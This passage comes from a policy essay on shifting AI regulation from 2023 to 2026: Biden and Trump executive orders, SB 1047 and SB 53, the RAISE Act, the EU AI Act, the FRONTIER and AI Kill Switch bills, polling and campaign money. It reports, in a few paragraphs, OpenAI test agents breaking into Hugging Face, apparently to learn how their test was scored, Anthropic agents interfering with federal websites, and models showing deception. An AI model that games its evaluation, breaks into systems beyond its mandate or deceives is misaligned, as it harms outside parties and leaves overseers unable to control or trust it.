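The same essay contains the most developed case against presuming catastrophe. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to matter as much as electricity did, but over decades. They distinguish better methods, such as a new language model, from the products people build with them and how people use those products. A laboratory can improve a method in months, but hospitals, courts and factories change much more slowly, particularly where mistakes are dangerous.

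They had earlier collected about 50 uses of software to predict people's behavior, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. Most used decades-old statistical techniques. A tool for predicting sepsis shows why institutions are cautious. It seemed accurate in its developer's tests, partly because it took account of whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases.

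Statistics on how many people use AI can also mislead. One survey found that 40 percent of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but that use accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. Factory owners gained little from electricity for almost 40 years, until they redesigned their factories around it.

The essay applies this to the fear that a machine will pursue its goals at people's expense. It argues that organizations give a system important decisions only after it has done well at less important ones, so a robot that stole paperclips because its owner wanted them quickly would never get control of a factory. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that leading models have already shown some deception, which could defeat such tests, but they consider it an engineering problem. They call catastrophic misalignment speculative, meaning that the true risk may be zero and further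 research could show whether it is.

The essay's evidence about hospitals and factories is good, but it concerns organizations with something to lose. A criminal using AI to break into a network needs no regulator's approval and can tolerate many failures. The essay answers that defenders can use AI too, and that email filters and better network security work whether a person or an AI wrote the attack. That may be right in the long run, but hospitals and small towns are often slow to install such defenses, for the reasons the essay gives. An AI developer can also give a new model wide access to the company's own computers long before the rest of the economy adopts the model.

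Narayanan and Kapoor describe what they see as the median outcome and decline to estimate probabilities. Someone can accept their median and still think a 5 percent chance of catastrophe justifies precautions. They credit regulators such as the Food and Drug Administration with keeping the spread of dangerous uses slow, and they support transparency requirements, whistleblower protection and incident reporting, so their argument doesn't favor removing rules in general.

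### What did not change

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill with a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. The margin exaggerates the opposition, because supporters of the moratorium, including Senator Ted Cruz, voted to remove it once a compromise had collapsed. Many opponents were mainly worried about children, musicians and the powers of the states, so the Senate's refusal to stop states from regulating AI does not show that fear of a catastrophe was widespread among senators.

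Newsom's experts reported in June 2025, recommending transparency, whistleblower protections and a system for reporting incidents. They thought the evidence of serious risk had grown since their March draft. On September 29, exactly a year after his veto, Newsom signed SB 53, another of Wiener's bills.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Models above 10²⁶ operations and $100 million | Models above 10²⁶ operations, with most duties only for developers with over $500 million in annual revenue |
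| Safety plan | Had to reflect reasonable care to prevent critical harm | Developer chooses its own standards, publishes them and must follow them |
| Release | Prohibited if the risk was unreasonable | Allowed, with a published report on the model |
| Outside check | Annual independent audit | No audit, but the developer must disclose its use of outside evaluators |
| Serious incidents | Report within 72 hours | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |

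SB 1047 would have let the attorney general argue that a developer's precautions were inadequate, whereas a developer can comply with SB 53 by publishing a weak plan and following it. SB 53 presumes that the largest models may be dangerous enough for the public to need information about them, much as Order 14110 did for the federal government. But SB 53 does not presume that a model is too dangerous to release until its developer has reduced the risk.

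New York moved toward the same position. The RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, would have prohibited developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December, just over a week after Order 14365, on the condition that legislators amend it to resemble California's law. The amendments dropped the prohibition but kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents.

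Even these milder laws were vulnerable to the federal government. Order 14365 singled out state laws that might force developers to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment. But it also directed the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national disclosure standard, so the White House had not ruled out disclosure requirements altogether.

### Refuted, outweighed or dropped?

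Officials do not seem to have thought the presumption had been refuted. Neither of Trump's orders cited evidence that advanced AI was less dangerous than governments had believed in 2023, and Newsom affirmed the danger while vetoing SB 1047. The two institutes kept testing for the same weapons risks. Skeptical scholars did become better organized, and Narayanan and Kapoor date this to the fight over that bill. But they expected experts to remain divided rather than agree that the danger was small.

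The best explanation for the federal government's shift is a change of office-holders. In July 2024, the Republican platform promised to repeal Order 14110. DeepSeek's R1 and *AI as Normal Technology* came out later, so neither can have caused the decision, though DeepSeek made it easier to defend. The new officials did have reasons, since Vance argued at length that the benefits of AI were enormous. They put a higher value on *B* than their predecessors had, but offered no new estimate of *p*.

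The people in charge stayed the same in California, at the Commission and at Anthropic, so new office-holders cannot explain the shift there. In these cases the presumption was mostly outweighed by the wish to keep an industry, the cost of complying without standards, and the futility of pausing alone. The clearest case is Newsom, who in 2025 accepted the threshold he had criticized in 2024, once the duties attached to it had become much lighter.

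How far each presumption fell also depended on its legal form. Trump could end reporting under Executive Order 14110 on his own because Biden had created the requirement by executive order. The European Commission needed the agreement of the European Parliament and the member governments to delay even part of the AI Act.

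## How much of the presumption of AI danger has returned since April 2026?

On April 7, 2026, six weeks after dropping its promise to pause, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too dangerous to release to the public because it was unusually good at breaking into computer systems. Although no law required it to, Anthropic held the model back and set up Project Glasswing, a $100 million coalition of companies, to strengthen defenses first.

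By May the Trump administration was considering a formal government review of new models before their release, although on his first day back in office Trump had revoked the duty to report safety tests. Tina Nguyen, cited in The Week's press digest *AI*, said the administration had changed course because Mythos had frightened national security officials. David Sacks, the venture capitalist who had advised Trump to leave the industry alone, had also lost his White House post in March. One commentator thought the plan was stricter than anything Joe Biden had done.

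The plan soon became much weaker. *The AI Safety Executive Order That Wasn't* (Lee, 2026) describes a draft order that invited developers to share models with the government up to 90 days before release and expressly ruled out penalties, licensing and preclearance. Even so, the White House cancelled the signing ceremony on May 21. Lee attributes this to a phone call from Sacks, while AI Central's *Free to Build* mentions lobbying by Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg. Trump said the order would get in the way of America's lead over China. On May 29 Lee wrote that federal AI safety regulation was on indefinite hold, but Trump signed an order four days later.

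### The June order

Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), has the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decide which models count as "covered frontier models", using classified tests of hacking ability. Developers may ask whether a model qualifies and may give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order denies officials any authority to require a license or permit for new models. Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, calls the May draft "nearly identical" to the signed order, which seems right apart from the signed order's shorter access window.

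Under Trump's order, the government again assumes that some models are dangerous enough to examine before release, but developers can decline to hand them over. The order identifies dangerous models by what they can do, so unlike a compute threshold, it could cover a model trained as cheaply as DeepSeek's R1 if the model were good enough at hacking. The NSA tests only for hacking, whereas Biden's order also covered biological weapons and loss of control, and required developers to report.

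### Hugging Face and the pauses

In July, a group of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out computer tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data. OpenAI disclosed its role on July 21. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) quotes the company as saying that the break-in happened during an internal test that prompts models to attempt advanced hacking. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated and reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack, apparently to find out how the test was scored.

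This attack was much better evidence than the thought experiment about a military drone that circulated in 2023. OpenAI's agents attacked a real company, which OpenAI had not intended. But OpenAI had told them to hack something, so the attack is stronger evidence that a leading developer could not contain its agents than that the agents had formed aims of their own. The failure to contain them may be serious enough for a regulator.

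The developers then paused some of their own work. OpenAI announced in August that it had paused one kind of training for two weeks, and it delayed its largest planned training run until August 28. Anthropic suspended outside tests of its models' hacking abilities, along with some of its riskier training, for several weeks. In late September, after further incidents, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models and said it would resume only when confident that it had additional safeguards.

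OpenAI's condition for resuming training resembles Anthropic's abandoned pledge, because training stops until somebody shows that it is safe to continue. This is a presumption of harm, but OpenAI applies it to itself, judges its own evidence and can drop it at any time.

### The accord and the elections

In September the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI called for slower development. Some critics suspected them of courting investors before their companies' stock market listings. Trump called the issue a "hoax", according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026), and House Speaker Mike Johnson said the companies could regulate themselves.

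On September 29 the White House had OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI sign an accord agreeing that advanced laboratories should follow safety protocols and set up internal teams to monitor their progress. AP reported that the accord is voluntary and 308 words long. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a former adviser to the FTC, told AP that it lacks the specific guidelines for tests and transparency reports contained in the voluntary commitments that leading companies made under Biden in 2023. If she is right, the accord is weak even for a voluntary agreement.

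Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Democrats take control in January 2027.

### What two bills would require

Members of the House introduced two bipartisan bills on July 23, two days after OpenAI's disclosure. One of them, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), was already being prepared before the attack. In June, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan had published a draft whose main duties applied only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

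The July bill covers anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and adds duties based on the developer's size. A developer is "large" if over the previous three years it took in more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI. It is "very large" if it took in more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion. The new test extends to well-funded laboratories that have barely started selling products.

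Every covered developer would have to publish a report on a new model by its release. Large developers would also have to register, publish and follow a safety framework that meets federal minimum requirements, and pay for a yearly audit of their compliance with it. Very large developers would have to hire a federally licensed organization to assess their precautions at least every six months.

These assessors would ask whether a developer's precautions are good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. This test is nearly the same as the decision rule for presumptions, where *p* is the probability of a catastrophe.

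A model that would bring $50 billion in benefits but could cause $5 trillion in damage would pass only if *p*, the probability of that damage, were below 50/5,050, or about 1 percent. The bill would have private organizations certify twice a year whether a model passes, though nobody knows how to measure *p* that precisely.

The assessors would have reason to be careful. An assessor could lose its license for verifying a model that had inadequate precautions, unless it had identified the problem and the developer had ignored its advice. The bill has no matching penalty for excessive caution. But developers would choose their own assessors and presumably prefer lenient ones.

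The official in charge could raise the bill's thresholds by regulation but could not lower them, so the bill would do little about small but capable models. Gavin Newsom had given the same weakness as a reason for vetoing SB 1047. The European Commission can designate a dangerous model even if it falls below the EU's threshold.

Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran sponsored the other bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026). It would require companies to be able to stop their most expensive systems and would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown.

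| | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations, in three tiers | Companies earning at least $500 million a year from AI systems that each took over $100 million of computing to develop |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours, or 24 if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Within 15 days |
| When the government can order a halt | An imminent catastrophic risk | After an incident has occurred |
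| If the company objects | The Commerce Secretary must justify the order at a hearing | The company must petition, and the order stays in force meanwhile |
| Highest daily fine for defying an order | $10 million | $20 million |

The bills assign the burden of proof in opposite ways. Under the FRONTIER Act, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, an emergency order would expire after 45 days, or 90 if the Secretary had made a full written finding, and would need a fresh finding to continue. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, a company could ask Homeland Security to reconsider, but the request would be denied if the department did not reply within five days. The government could therefore more easily act before a disaster under the FRONTIER Act, and more easily keep a system switched off after one under the AI Kill Switch Act.

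The attack on Hugging Face might not qualify as an incident under the AI Kill Switch Act. Broadband Breakfast points out that the bill excludes events during structured testing and applies to systems that companies offer to others, whereas the attack began in a test of an unreleased model. The government could argue that the exclusion ends when agents leave the test and enter someone else's computers, but the bill's wording would give a company a good counterargument. The FRONTIER Act covers models in internal use, and its definition of an incident includes loss of control, with no general exception for tests. It would probably have required OpenAI to report the attack within 72 hours.

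Neither bill had become law by early December. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported in September that Obernolte hoped for a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and thought a full House vote was possible in December. Instead, Trahan started rewriting it. As introduced, the bill would stop states from imposing new duties on the subjects it covers, but her November 19 outline would displace only weaker state laws. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that she might proceed without him. The AI Kill Switch Act was still in the Homeland Security Committee in late November.

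The Senate had more AI bills but was no closer to passing one. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, lists Kennedy's proposal, a safety bill from Josh Hawley, and Bernie Sanders's plan to ban AI more intelligent than people. In September, senators expected none of them to advance. On December 4, AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reported that there was still no consensus on what a final law should contain.

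### One model under three sets of rules

Suppose a company with $1 billion in yearly revenue has trained a model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations and wants to release it in California and Europe. That is twice the American thresholds and 20 times the European one. The table lists what the law required of the company before the release.

| | Late 2023 | August 2025 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal | Report training plans, security and test results, once the Commerce Department starts to require it | Nothing | Nothing, but it may offer the government access for up to 30 days |
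| California | Nothing | Nothing | Publish a safety framework and follow it, and publish a report on the model |
| European Union | Nothing | Notify the Commission, test the model, assess and reduce its risks, and protect it from theft | The same, with fines for violations |

The federal entry for 2023 counts a reporting duty that might not have applied to anyone until late January 2024. Biden signed Order 14110 on October 30, 2023, and gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring reports.

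California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. The company's revenue exceeds $500 million, so it is subject to the law's full duties and to penalties of up to $1 million per violation. A smaller developer with the same model would still have to publish a report on it, but not a safety framework.

The European duties for new models began on August 2, 2025, while providers of models already on the market got two more years to comply. Since August 2, 2026, Article 101 of the AI Act has allowed the Commission to fine a provider of these models up to 3 percent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For this company the limit would be $30 million. The Commission can also tell a provider to restrict or withdraw a model, and can fine one that refuses.

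Very little of the increase shown in the table, from one binding set of duties in 2023 to two heavier ones in 2026, came after Mythos. A column for March 2026 would differ from the December column only in the European fines and the federal offer of a voluntary review. The European Union had adopted the AI Act, including the start date for the fines, in 2024, and Newsom had signed SB 53 in 2025. Both laws were passed while policy was otherwise turning against the presumption of danger.

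The company did not need permission to release its model in any of the nine entries, so it did not have to persuade a regulator in advance that the model was safe. The burden of production did return, because the company had to produce information. In Europe, it also had to take precautions.

The FRONTIER Act would not change that for this company. Its revenue of $1 billion a year is too low for it to count as "very large", so it would not need a licensed assessor. But it would need the yearly audit if it had spent $1 billion on AI over three years.

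It would probably also come under the AI Kill Switch Act. A common AI chip, Nvidia's H100, can do about 10¹⁵ operations per second and might manage 40 percent of that in practice. Training the model would then take

2 × 10²⁶ / (4 × 10¹⁴) = 5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds

or about 139 million chip-hours. At $2 an hour, that is $278 million, well above the bill's $100 million. The company would be covered if at least half of its revenue came from such systems.

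Other states are adding their own duties. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Illinois lawmakers passed SB 315 in 2026. Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* describes it as a measure to make the largest models more transparent and accountable. Rep. Lori Trahan's office listed all three states' laws as targets of the FRONTIER Act's original preemption clause, which covers transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting. Her rewrite would let states keep any rules stricter than the federal ones.

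### Where policy loosened

Colorado moved the other way when it replaced its 2024 AI law, the first comprehensive one passed by a state. That law required both developers and users of high-risk systems to manage risks and guard against discrimination. Governor Jared Polis signed its replacement, SB 189, on May 14, 2026, five weeks after the Mythos announcement. According to AI Central, the new law focuses on organizations that use AI to make important decisions about people. They must disclose that use and allow a human review, and only the attorney general can enforce the law. It takes effect on January 1, 2027. National Law Review gives the same date for California's rules on automated decisions.

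The European Union also postponed its rules for high-risk uses until December 2027 or later, as the Commission had proposed. The amending law entered into force on July 27, 2026, six days before most of those rules would have begun to apply. From December 2026, the same law bans AI systems that generate sexual images of children, or intimate images of people without their consent.

According to AI Central, the Colorado law, the June order and the first draft of the Obernolte-Trahan bill all regulate how people use AI and leave developers alone. That describes Colorado and the White House fairly well, but the European Union delayed its rules on use and kept the duties for the most capable models. The later FRONTIER Act also regulates developers directly.

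The repealed Colorado law and the postponed European rules mostly concern ordinary harms, such as unfair decisions about jobs and loans, rather than catastrophe. The evidence for these harms was already much better in 2023 than the evidence for catastrophic risk, so it is odd that governments relaxed these rules. One reason may be that they apply to thousands of employers, banks and hospitals, whereas only a few companies train models above 10²⁶ operations.

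Trump's position hardly changed. After the chief executives' warnings, he wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. He has not specifically threatened to veto the FRONTIER Act, but his administration has opposed binding safety rules throughout.

### Opinion, practice and law

Public opinion clearly favors regulation. In an AP-NORC poll in September, 64 percent of Americans thought AI was developing too fast, and National Law Review cites an October survey in which 66 percent of registered voters wanted more regulation. These polls do not show how many people fear a catastrophe. Voters also approved more than 40 local and state measures to restrict data centers, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Such measures usually have more to do with land, water and electricity bills than with AI danger.

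Among specialists, the best sign of movement is agreement between former opponents. Dean Ball, who worked on Trump's AI Action Plan, and Ben Buchanan, who advised Biden on AI, jointly called for developers to be required to have independent experts audit their safety claims. Warnings from company leaders are weaker evidence of a change because some of them had given similar warnings before. In 2025, Dario Amodei put the chance of a very bad outcome at one in four, and in 2023 he and Sam Altman signed the statement on extinction risk from AI.

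Government practice changed more than the statutes did. Roll Call quotes Hawley saying that the administration was already doing some informal testing of advanced models. The FTC began investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies over possible dangers to consumers. In October, after Anthropic disclosed that its agents had interfered with federal websites, the White House said that notifying the government and fixing the problem were "not optional", AP reported. Democratic committee leaders in the House asked five companies to report safety incidents within 48 hours, which is faster than either pending bill would normally require.

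There is a good case that the presumption has returned. An administration that had treated safety rules as an obstacle now wants to examine certain models before release. Companies have halted valuable work until they can show it is safe, and two of them have agreed to let outside evaluators in. Officials treat failure to disclose an incident as misconduct. The earlier test for a policy presumption was whether an assumption changes who has to prove what, and this one apparently does in daily dealings between companies and the government.

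The opposing argument is that almost all of this is voluntary. A company that stayed out of the June framework, ignored the September accord and turned down the committee leaders' request would break no federal law. AP concluded in October that the country was further from governing AI than it had been a few years earlier. That is correct for federal law, since Order 14110 required reports and nothing has replaced it. Voluntary practices can also end quickly, as Anthropic's pledge to pause did after less than three years.

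Both accounts fit the evidence because they describe different governments. The presumption has legal force for developers in California or Europe, though mostly from laws that predate Mythos. In the federal government, it is a working assumption that officials act on when companies cooperate. It still falls well short of what the pause letter and Altman's licensing proposal called for in 2023.

The new Congress could narrow the gap. Maria Cantwell, who is likely to lead the Senate Commerce Committee, has called for independent audits before a model's release, which would go further than the FRONTIER Act. But most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so Democrats would need at least four Republicans. Even with every Democrat's vote, overriding a veto would take 11 Republicans in the Senate and about 31 in the House. Lieu wants the AI Kill Switch Act passed before this Congress ends on January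 3, 2027. Any bill that has not become law by then will lapse, and its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

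## Do the causes found in antitrust explain the changes in AI policy?

The antitrust presumption may have weakened because of better evidence, organized persuasion, business interests, or events outside the field such as foreign competition. Each of these possible causes has a counterpart in AI policy, and a simple first test is whether that counterpart came before the policy change it is meant to explain.

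American federal policy on AI has changed three times. President Joe Biden ordered developers to report on their largest models in October 2023. President Donald Trump revoked that order in January 2025, and in June 2026 he set up voluntary government testing of models before release.

### Public worry and the three turns

Since 2021 the Pew Research Center has asked Americans whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. Pew Research Center's *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI* (2026) gives the percentage who were more concerned, counting independents with the party they lean toward:

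| | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 37 | 38 | 52 | 51 | 50 | 52 |
| Republicans | 45 | 45 | 59 | 55 | 50 | 49 |
| Democrats | 31 | 31 | 46 | 46 | 51 | 56 |

Nearly all of the overall increase in public worry came between December 2022 and August 2023, after OpenAI released ChatGPT and before Biden signed his order. Public worry may therefore have encouraged the order. But ChatGPT could also have alarmed officials directly, in which case worry and regulation would have risen together without either causing the other.

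Public opinion does not explain the revocation well. Overall concern about AI had barely changed by 2024, when the Republican platform promised to repeal Biden's order even though Republicans were more worried about AI than Democrats. Democrats have since become the more worried group. Concern among liberal Democrats rose from 45 percent in 2023 to 63 percent in 2026, while among conservative Republicans it fell by 14 points. Voters seem to have moved toward positions their leaders already held. Or people may trust a technology less when the other party is in charge of it.

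Other polls changed more before the June 2026 order. In April 2025, 44 percent of Americans told Quinnipiac University that AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives. *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm* (Birnbaum, 2026) reports that 55 percent said so by mid-March 2026. Quinnipiac interviewed 1,397 adults, with a margin of error of 3.3 points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the increase. Pew's question may miss such a shift because it has a middle option, which people can keep choosing even as they become more negative. In June 2026, 37 percent of the 3,488 adults in the sample chose it, according to Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026).

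Gallup and Bentley University found that attitudes to AI improved for two years before the share of adults who thought it did more harm than good rose from 31 percent to nearly 40 percent, according to Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds*. The earlier improvement may have made it easier for politicians to relax the rules, but it didn't mean the public wanted this. In Quinnipiac's March 2026 poll, 74 percent thought the government was doing too little to regulate AI, which HotHardware's *Majority Of Americans Say AI Does More Harm Than Good, Poll Finds* describes as only a small increase on the year before.

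Greater use of AI has not reassured people either. The share of adults who use chatbots rose from 33 percent in 2024 to 49 percent in February 2026. Most of the 5,119 people surveyed that month for Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) thought AI was advancing too quickly.

Quinnipiac finished its March interviews before Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, so the public had soured on AI before the Trump administration changed course. In the March poll, 70 percent expected AI to reduce job opportunities, and 65 percent opposed an AI data center in their community. But the June order deals only with hacking. If voters had caused the change, the order would probably have addressed their complaints more directly.

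### What voters said in November

The November 2026 elections came too late to explain the June order, but they may affect what Congress does next. Nazzaro and Frazin, in *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, report that 23 percent of voters in NBC's exit poll called data centers "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33 percent called them a major factor. Crowell & Moring cite the same total, 56 percent, as the share moved by "AI and data centers". But Nazzaro and Frazin describe the question as being about data centers, as does CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026), so someone worried only about electricity bills could have answered "crucial".

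These polls have such large samples that question wording affects the results more than sampling error does. The national voter poll in ABC News' *Voter Polls for 2026 US House Election* (2026) had about 79,500 respondents for most questions.

Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) describes an August survey that asked 1,000 adults to explain their views on data centers in their own words. Environmental damage came up in 28 percent of answers, harm to quality of life in 15 percent and utility costs in 10 percent. Only 13 percent expressed a broad distrust of AI or its makers. Emerson College Polling's *Opposition to data centers growing* (2026) reports that opposition rose from 42 percent in December 2025 to 63 percent in July 2026. Pew's measure of concern about AI has grown much more slowly.

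Estimates of how many people think AI harms society vary. In an October poll by ABC News, the *Washington Post* and Ipsos, 57 percent called AI bad for society and 42 percent called it good, according to Political Wire's *Most Americans Say AI Is Bad for Society* (2026). NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports, citing the NBC exit poll, that two-thirds of voters expected AI to do more harm than good. The two-thirds figure looks too high, because Scripps News' *Inside the coalition that powered Democrats’ midterm victory* reports that 65 percent of Democratic House voters in CNN's final data thought AI would mostly hurt society. For two-thirds of all voters to agree, other voters would have to be more negative than Democrats. In April, Fox News' *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks* found the opposite, with 53 percent of Republicans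 viewing AI favorably.

Lau and colleagues write that voters appear to have given lawmakers a mandate on AI. The polls support this for data centers but much less for catastrophic risk. CBS News (2026) reports that roughly nine in ten voters called government corruption a major factor in their vote, and about as many named the cost of living. Fewer than three in ten Democratic House voters told CNN that data centers were crucial, and about half thought neither party could handle AI better.

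On November 9, six days after the election, the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill on federal permits that would also protect customers from the cost of supplying data centers with electricity. But the FRONTIER Act was still waiting for a vote in December.

Voters tell pollsters they want safety rules. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that in late September, 73 percent of respondents were concerned about AI's potential threat to human survival and 86 percent supported independent safety standards for AI companies. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026), 71 percent preferred candidates who supported stricter guardrails. A politician who voted for safety rules would therefore risk little with the public but might not gain many votes.

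### Do warnings of extinction crowd out other concerns?

Critics of the 2023 warnings feared that talk of extinction would distract people from harms AI was already doing. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this in three online experiments with 9,300 Americans and 1,500 Britons between February and June 2024, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. Participants read five headlines with short introductions about existential risk, present harms such as bias and misinformation, or AI's benefits. A control group read none.

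The headlines about extinction slightly raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. Ratings for present harms also rose, by 0.18 points in the first experiment and by a smaller, statistically uncertain amount in the third. Participants in the third experiment thought present harms were more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

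One result favored the critics. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing many hypotheses. They repeated the measurement in the larger third experiment and found an increase of 0.11 points. Their reported p-value implies a 95 percent confidence interval from about −0.18 to 0.40 for that change, so a fall as large as 0.42 looks unlikely.

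These experiments measured people's opinions just after they read headlines. Legislatures and agencies have limited time and staff, so they might neglect present harms even if the public does not. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the experiments leave open questions about funding, expertise and regulatory attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential policy agendas can make documented harms less visible.

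Growing concern about catastrophe in 2026 is unlikely to have caused Colorado and the European Union (EU) to relax their rules on ordinary harms that year. Both had begun to do so in 2025, when most governments were becoming less interested in catastrophic risk. The European Commission proposed its delay in November 2025, and Colorado also postponed its law that year.

It is harder to tell whether warnings persuaded officials. The open letters of 2023 came before Biden's order and could have influenced it. But they reached everybody at once, so researchers cannot compare officials who received them with similar officials who did not. Ash and colleagues could make that kind of comparison because only some judges took Manne's course. The June 2026 order cannot have been a response to the calls for slower development from the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, which came only that September.

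### Money on both sides

Companies that wanted weaker merger law faced few organized opponents with comparable funds, whereas in AI a leading developer has helped pay for the campaign for stricter rules.

The main group on the other side is Leading the Future, a network of political committees that favors light federal regulation. Its largest donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, who together gave $25 million, and the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. The group began in August 2025 (HR NEWS, 2026, *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms*), seven months after Trump revoked Biden's order and three months after the House first voted to stop states from enforcing their AI laws, so it can't have caused either. It may have encouraged Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws, since it backs candidates who oppose what Fox News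 calls a patchwork of state regulations (*AI-backed super PAC expands into multiple GOP primaries after claiming early wins*).

The campaign group's donors could reach the president without it. AP notes that the head of Andreessen and Horowitz's firm advises Trump on science and technology. The clearest case of business influence involved no campaign spending. In May 2026, lobbying by David Sacks and technology executives appears to have delayed Trump's testing order by twelve days and shortened the testing period, without changing the direction of policy.

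Public First, which wants stricter rules, spent more than $63 million on the midterms, according to NDTV Profit. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave half of the $80 million raised by Public First's committee, Public First Action. Leading the Future spent at least $54 million. Forty-one of its 48 candidates for Congress won, compared with 10 of Public First's 17.

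These win rates are weak evidence of influence, because Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats. UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost* explains that the group spent mostly on primaries, where it hoped to shape candidates' views on AI policy. Some winners then took positions its donors dislike. For example, the group spent over $2 million on advertisements supporting Byron Donalds, the incoming Republican governor of Florida, who endorsed state AI rules.

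The most expensive direct contest was a Democratic primary in New York in June. Leading the Future spent $8 million against Alex Bores, who had written the state's AI law, and Public First spent $15 million for him. Bores lost even though more was spent for him than against him. His defeat might still frighten other legislators, but it also provoked a backlash among OpenAI's employees, and Brockman withdrew a planned second donation of $25 million.

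Both groups spent far less than Elon Musk, who spent more than $445 million on the midterms, according to The Straits Times' *US midterms*. Musk runs a company that trains large models, and he reportedly lobbied against the testing order in May. But he has many other interests, so his spending cannot all be attributed to AI.

Business interests explain the details of federal policy better than its changes in direction. They may matter more from 2027, because a determined group can stop a bill more easily than it can get one passed.

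### New evidence and sudden events

| Change in federal policy | Came before it | Came too late to explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Biden's order, October 2023 | ChatGPT, GPT-4, the open letters, the rise in public concern | The January 2024 experiments on biological weapons |
| Trump's revocation, January 2025 | The Republican platform, Trump's election | Leading the Future, *AI as Normal Technology* |
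| Trump's testing order, June 2026 | Mythos, Sacks's departure from the White House, Quinnipiac's March poll | The attack on Hugging Face, the chief executives' warnings, the midterms |

Specialists' estimates of the danger did not change much before governments acted. Hoes and Gilardi cite a survey of machine learning researchers, published in 2018, in which the median respondent gave a 5 percent chance of an outcome such as human extinction. A much larger survey in late 2023 had the same median. But researchers in the 2023 survey expected machines to outperform people at every task 13 years sooner than those in a similar survey the year before. Officials in 2023 were probably reacting to the same products that had changed the researchers' forecasts about timing.

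In antitrust, an outside event could change policy without providing evidence about the presumption. Imports of Japanese cars, for example, did not show whether concentrated markets do harm. In AI, the most important events have also provided evidence. Mythos, for example, showed how well a model could break into computer systems. The June order's narrow focus on hacking suggests that officials were responding to what they had learned about this danger, since general political pressure would more likely have produced a broader order.

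Evidence was not enough by itself, though, and who receives it may matter as much as how strong it is. After Anthropic reported in 2025 on biological weapons and automated spying, the administration's next major step was to attack state AI laws. By the time of Mythos, Sacks had left his post and national security officials were alarmed.

Legislators' beliefs have to be inferred from their actions. In November 2026, members of both parties formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus in the House with more than two dozen members, about 6 percent of the chamber. This suggests that interest in AI safety crosses party lines but is far from widespread.

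### Why American AI policy moved faster

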